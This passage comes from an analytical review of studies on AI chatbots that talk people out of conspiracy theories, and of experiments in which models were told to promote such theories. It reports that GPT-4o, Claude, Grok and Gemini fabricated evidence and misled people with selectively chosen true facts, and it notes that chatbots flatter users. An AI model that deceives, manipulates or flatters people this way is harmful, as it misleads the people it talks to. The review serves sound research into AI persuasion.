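| Trust in the official explanation | +2.43 (not significant) | +5.13 |

The results in the first three rows are very consistent. The last row shows that the method is limited when facts are scarce. After the assassination attempt on Trump, the AI made people less sure of their own theory but did not significantly raise their trust in the official account. Costello and colleagues point out that the official account consisted of little more than an admission that security had failed. More was known about Kirk's killer, and in that experiment the AI argued much as it does against older theories and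 trust in the official account rose. The effect did not differ reliably between Republicans and Democrats in either experiment.

So the method can work on a theory that is only days old, which partly answers the commentary's question. In the press, Uko (2026) went further, writing in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* that chatbots can counter such theories "before they become deeply entrenched". That would be a strong argument for acting early, and the researchers also suggest that new beliefs may not have hardened yet. But the drop in belief was about half as large as for older theories, and no experiment has compared an early conversation with a late one about the same event.

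Speed is also a weak point. The researchers began three days after the attempt on Trump's life and six days after Kirk's death, by which time journalists had established the basic facts. In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, the AI told the participant that Kirk had not been murdered, probably because it relied on training data from before the killing. Only seven of these conversations involved people who held a conspiracy theory, and excluding all 34 made no real difference to the immediate results.

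Ordinary chatbots made similar mistakes in public. According to The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* (2025), the X account of the chatbot Perplexity posted a false statement the day after the shooting, and other chatbots gave contradictory or inaccurate answers. An AI that gets a basic fact wrong could easily strengthen suspicion that someone is hiding the truth. Costello and colleagues describe their two experiments as case studies and expect the method to fail for some events. They also note that an early theory may turn out to be true, in which case one would hope the AI fails to talk people out of it.

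### Reaching believers who do not volunteer

Even if the AI works on every kind of theory, it can't help people who never talk to it. In the 2024 paper, Costello, Pennycook and Rand suggested showing accurate AI summaries to people who search for conspiracy-related terms. Bago and Bonnefon objected that a short summary written for a generic search loses the dialogue's two main strengths, its length and its fit to the individual. The Trump and Kirk experiments support their objection, since a fixed list of facts had far less effect than a conversation.

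Bago and Bonnefon's other idea was AI accounts on social media that reply to people who post conspiracy theories. Such replies can address what a person wrote, but Bago and Bonnefon thought that users might find them intrusive and block the accounts. Rand, who is more hopeful, said in The Wall Street Journal's *How AI Talks People Out of Conspiracy Theories* (2026) that these bots were "coming soon to X and Facebook" and that other people who open the comments may also read the reply. Those people would be reading an answer to somebody else's reasons, though, which makes them more like the people who read the list of facts, so the effect on each of them may be small.

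Bago and Bonnefon propose relying on friends and relatives, who are often desperate for a way to help. They could coax a believer into talking to the AI, or use it to prepare for the argument themselves, borrowing its facts and dispassionate tone. This idea has some support, since the dialogue also works when people think a human expert is writing. But a friend or relative is not a neutral expert, and years of quarrels over the same subject may influence the believer more than the quality of the evidence.

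Rabb and colleagues also suggest advertisements for the DebunkBot website and recommendations from people whom believers trust. They warn that believers might think the chatbot is part of the conspiracy and end up more convinced. To prevent this, they suggest being open about the AI's purpose and instructions. Some experimental evidence supports this, since telling participants that the AI aimed to change their minds did not remove the effect in *Just the facts*. But those participants had already agreed to the conversation, and the same announcement might put off people who are still deciding whether to start one.

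Many people already ask commercial chatbots about conspiracy theories, but the 2024 results don't automatically apply to those conversations. Rand told The Wall Street Journal that the information these chatbots give is mostly "pretty good", but that they are also built to produce answers the user likes. Without DebunkBot's instructions, they may correct a believer or flatter them.

The average effect on a population is roughly the effect on people who finish the conversation multiplied by the share who finish it. If one in ten visitors finished, as on the DebunkBot website, and each one's belief fell by 12 points, the average drop across all visitors would be 1.2 points. The average drop across all believers would be even smaller, because most of them will never visit the site.

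## Whether the same method can spread false beliefs

Someone could also use the 2024 study's method to promote conspiracy theories. The researchers gave the model a position and told it to persuade people, and someone else could give it the opposite position. John Kerr, a public health researcher at the University of Otago, called the method "a double-edged sword" in Science Media Centre's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs* and asked whether a chatbot would be just as persuasive if told to convince people that conspiracies are true.

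Other commentators had similar worries. McKay and Trippas (2024), in *Scientists trained AI to talk people out of conspiracy theories*, asked what the result means for true beliefs. They worried most about ordinary use, in which a person unknowingly asks a slanted question and the chatbot repeats the slant in its answer. Gianluca Demartini, a data scientist at the University of Queensland, told López Lloreda in *Could AI help curb conspiracy theory beliefs* (first published by Undark in October 2024) that hostile actors could use such models to win people over to conspiracy theories or to a candidate. Bago and Bonnefon warned in one sentence of their commentary that AI programs without proper training might "convince people to adopt dubious beliefs".

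In the 2024 paper, Costello and colleagues themselves wrote that AI models could well persuade people of falsehoods without guardrails, the training and instructions meant to stop a model from producing harmful or false content. They called it a key open question whether AI argues more effectively for true claims than for false ones, and noted that lies might make more compelling arguments.

### Why truth might have an advantage

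If evidence is what changes people's minds, as the team believes, true claims should have an advantage because they usually have more and better evidence behind them. An AI arguing that the moon landing was faked, for example, has little good evidence to cite.

Persuading people with evidence protects them from false beliefs only if the AI sticks to real evidence or they notice when it doesn't. Few people can check a claim in the middle of a conversation, and an invented document can sound as specific as a real one. A dishonest AI might therefore be as persuasive as an honest one, or more so, because it can make up the fact that a particular person would find convincing.

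### The bunking experiments

Costello and colleagues tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. The first version, from January 2026, reported three experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 2,724 participants. The July version added a fourth experiment with newer models, bringing the total to 3,996 participants.

Participants were Americans who named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75 on the belief scale. The researchers randomly assigned them to an AI that argued against the theory ("debunking") or for it ("bunking"). In every experiment except the third, the instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence, whichever side it argued.

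Using participants who were uncertain about a theory makes the comparison fair, because the same kind of person hears each side. However, the effects can't be compared directly with those in the 2024 study, where participants already leaned towards their theory and had more belief to lose. There was no control group, because unrelated chats had hardly changed belief in earlier experiments. A demand effect may therefore account for some of the change, but it would be present on both sides, so it matters less for the comparison between them.

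| GPT-4o experiments | Guardrails removed | Standard model | Standard model told to be accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,092 | 814 | 818 |
| Rise in belief after bunking (points) | 13.6 | 11.9 | 4.55 |
| Fall in belief after debunking (points) | 12.1 | 12.9 | 10.98 |
| Bunking claims rated false | 26.5% | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| Debunking claims rated false | 11.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

In the first two experiments, bunking and debunking were about equally effective. The confidence intervals are consistent with an advantage for debunking of at most about 1 point in the first experiment and 3.6 in the second. Kerr's question therefore has a fairly clear answer for GPT-4o, at least among undecided people. OpenAI's guardrails made almost no difference, since the standard model tried to argue for the conspiracy theory in 97% of bunking conversations, as often as the version without guardrails.

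One participant in the second experiment initially gave a rating of 49 to the claim that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied several pieces of fabricated evidence, the participant rated the claim 99.

Participants also liked the bunking AI better. In the first experiment, they rated it 6.15 out of 10 for telling them things they hadn't heard before, compared with 5.14 for the debunking AI. They also rated its arguments as stronger and its manner as more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose slightly more than it did with the debunking AI. One likely reason is that participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so the debunking AI had to contradict them while the bunking AI could agree.

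A later sentence in the paper, based on pooled data from all four experiments, reports higher ratings for debunking instead. It gives a trust gap of 0.09 standard deviations, the same size as the gap in favour of bunking in each of the first two experiments. The label appears to have been swapped, though the newer models in the fourth experiment could also have reversed the ratings.

### Large changes and corrections

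In the first experiment, 16% of participants in the debunking group moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% in the bunking group, a difference that the averages don't show. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing large changes of mind. However, some of this difference is probably due to the scale. Participants had to start at 60 or below to rise by 40 points, and at 40 or above to fall by 40. With an average start of 55, more people had room for a large fall than for a large rise.

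The corrections are a stronger reason for optimism. Before leaving, everyone in the bunking group read a notice that the AI may have used false information, then talked to a second AI that rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.81 points lower than before the bunking. The participant whose belief in chemtrails had reached 99 ended at 10.

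These were close to ideal conditions for a correction. An AI with access to the whole conversation corrected participants within minutes, after the researchers had admitted to the deception. A person misled by a chatbot at home has none of these advantages. Because the researchers had to correct everyone, the experiments also can't show how long a false belief lasts if nobody corrects it.

### Telling the AI to be accurate

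In the third experiment, the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking worked about as well as before, but the effect of bunking fell by roughly two thirds.

The instruction reduced the effect of bunking in two ways. In 14.8% of the bunking conversations, the model did not argue for the theory. It often started to lay out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it raised belief 64% as much as the standard model had without the instruction. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to the conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory, but the split appears more even in their numbers. If the model had always complied, bunking would have raised belief by nearly 8 points, compared with 11.9 without the instruction,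 so weaker arguments account for about 4 of the 7 points lost.

The weaker arguments matter to whether truth has an advantage, because once the AI can't invent evidence, the side with less real evidence does worse, as one would expect if people respond to evidence. Among comparable conversations in which the model complied, bunking was about 3 points less effective than debunking, although the interval only just excludes zero (0.06 to 6.12). The researchers label the whole third experiment exploratory because they did not register it separately. Its participants were also about eleven years younger on average than those in the first two, so the comparison across experiments is not randomised.

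Accurate bunking still raised belief by 4.55 points. An AI can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, a practice called paltering. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, bunking raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. A fact-checker who checks each claim in such a conversation may find few errors.

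### Newer models

The fourth experiment used four of the most advanced models available at the time, with their developers' normal safety settings, and three of them readily promoted conspiracy theories.

| Model | Rise after bunking (points) | Fall after debunking (points) | Bunking claims rated false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |
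| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 behaved very differently. It argued for the theory in 21.4% of bunking conversations, openly declined in 15.6% and argued against the theory in 62.5%. As a result, belief in the bunking group fell by 14 points. The paper's abstract slightly overstates this resistance by describing GPT-5.2 as almost entirely refusing to promote conspiracies, since it did promote them in about one conversation in five. GPT-5.2 still shows that a developer can build a capable model that mostly resists such instructions, though the other three models show that developers don't do so by default.

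The participants also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion willing to publish a post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion willing to publish one against it rose by 22.2 points. After bunking, willingness to post in favour rose by less than 9 points with both Claude and Grok, and neither rise quite reached statistical significance. In conversations where the model followed its instructions, debunking shifted posts about three times as much as bunking.

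People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately find plausible. If this holds for real posts, people misled by a chatbot are less likely to spread the falsehood than the belief ratings suggest. But the posts were imaginary, so participants did not risk real embarrassment.

The paper's title changed along with its contents. The January title stated that language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies, and the authors concluded that the models were potent promoters of both truth and falsehood, with some possible remedies. The July title adds "unless it is truth constrained", and the conclusion puts more weight on what developers choose to build. The new wording is somewhat too reassuring, because an effect of 4.55 points remained under the accuracy instruction.

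Guardrails also depend on who controls the model, and a developer's safety settings don't stop someone who builds a chatbot to spread a conspiracy theory. According to Futurism's *Anti-Vaxx Bots*, an anti-vaccine activist in Texas trained a chatbot called Neo-LLM on more than 100,000 dubious articles.

### Whether more persuasive models are less accurate

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of AI persuasion so far, also suggests that AI dialogues could spread falsehoods without anyone intending it. Rand was one of its two senior authors. In the study, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom each talked with one of 19 models, which argued for set positions across 707 political issues. The researchers then checked 466,769 of the models' claims.

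A model's persuasiveness depended mainly on how many factual claims it made. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be persuasive, and worked better than storytelling or appeals to the listener's moral values. This fits the team's view of why DebunkBot works.

The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The March 2025 version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Across all models and conditions, 81% of claims were accurate.

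The falsehoods don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Inaccurate claims also weren't associated with greater persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A model pushed to produce more and more facts presumably runs out of accurate ones.

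The results for newer models in the table above also suggest that false claims are a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. Claude made the fewest false claims and had the largest bunking effect, while Gemini made the most and had the smallest. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and Gemini also complied less often. But if false claims are a by-product, a developer can require accuracy without making a model much less persuasive when it argues for the truth. In the third GPT-4o experiment, debunking lost little of its effect under such a requirement.

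The British study also suggests that guardrails have limits. With extra training for persuasion, a small open model that anyone could run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a propagandist doesn't need a leading company's product. A propagandist does need an audience, however, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people outside a paid survey will sit through long political conversations with an AI. The difficulty of reaching people who don't volunteer limits chatbots that spread false beliefs as well as those that correct them.

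### Who decides which theories are false

Some philosophers would object to the debunking too. Before a chatbot can argue people out of false theories, someone has to decide which theories are false, and that person may be wrong or have interests of their own. Three years before DebunkBot, Dentith (2021) argued in *Debunking conspiracy theories* that using the word "debunk" prejudges the question, because it implies that the theories are wrong and that somebody ought to show it. Dentith would rather have researchers investigate conspiracy theories than debunk them.

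The underlying dispute is over whether conspiracy theories are suspect as a class. Generalists think one can call belief in them irrational without looking at any particular theory. Particularists think each theory has to be judged on its own evidence, which Dentith and Tsapos describe as the dominant view among philosophers who work on the subject.

DebunkBot's conversations are particularist in one way, since the AI answers the specific evidence a person gives, but its instructions were to argue against whatever conspiracy theory the participant named, without first checking whether it was true. In 1.2% of cases, the theory was unambiguously true. Some participants, for example, named MK-Ultra, a covert CIA project.

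The study had too little data to show whether the AI could talk people out of true theories, though the Los Angeles Times called it an encouraging sign that the bot was "unable" to do so. Only about 26 of the 2,190 participants (1.2%) named a true theory. In these cases belief rose by 6.51 points relative to the control group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52, which is compatible with the AI doing serious damage to true beliefs or none.

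Costello and colleagues also reported that the effect on true theories differed from the effect on the others by 20.57 points, with an interval from 8 to 33. This is better evidence that the AI was less effective at reducing belief in true theories. Oddly, though, the difference was estimated much more precisely than the effect on true theories, even though it is calculated from that effect. This is probably because the second calculation estimated the scatter of the ratings from the whole sample, where it was smaller. With so few people, the result depends heavily on the assumption that the same scatter applies to true theories.

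The authors have stronger evidence from a professional fact-checker, whom they hired to assess all 128 claims the AI made in example conversations covering the 11 main types of theory. The fact-checker rated 127 as true, one as misleading and none as false, and found no liberal or conservative bias. If the claims were a random sample, zero false claims out of 128 would suggest a true falsehood rate below about 2.3%. But they came from a small number of conversations, so the real upper limit is higher. The automated check in the 2026 experiments rated 4.0% of GPT-4o's debunking claims as false even when the model had instructions to be accurate. The model and checker were different, but a few percent is probably more realistic than zero.

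Costello and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that not all conspiracy theories are false. They ran the participants' own theories through the same automated check, which classed 91% as false and 2% as true. At those rates, an AI that argued against every theory would be right most of the time, but in 10,000 conversations it would try to persuade about 200 people to give up a true belief.

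Someone arguing against a false theory can still manipulate a believer by hiding the aim of the conversation or leaving out anything that might help the other side. Rand answered the first concern when he told Nieman Lab that the dialogues also work when participants know the AI's aim. Omissions are harder to rule out with a fact-check, because the bunking experiments showed how far an AI can mislead people with claims that are individually true. Reviewers would have to judge whether the AI conceded the points that the believer got right.

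The best reply may be that the chatbot hardly needs an instruction to persuade. In *Just the facts*, an AI that only offered facts still reduced belief. Someone who finds debunking paternalistic could tell the chatbot to be accurate without assigning it a side, and let readers draw their own conclusions.
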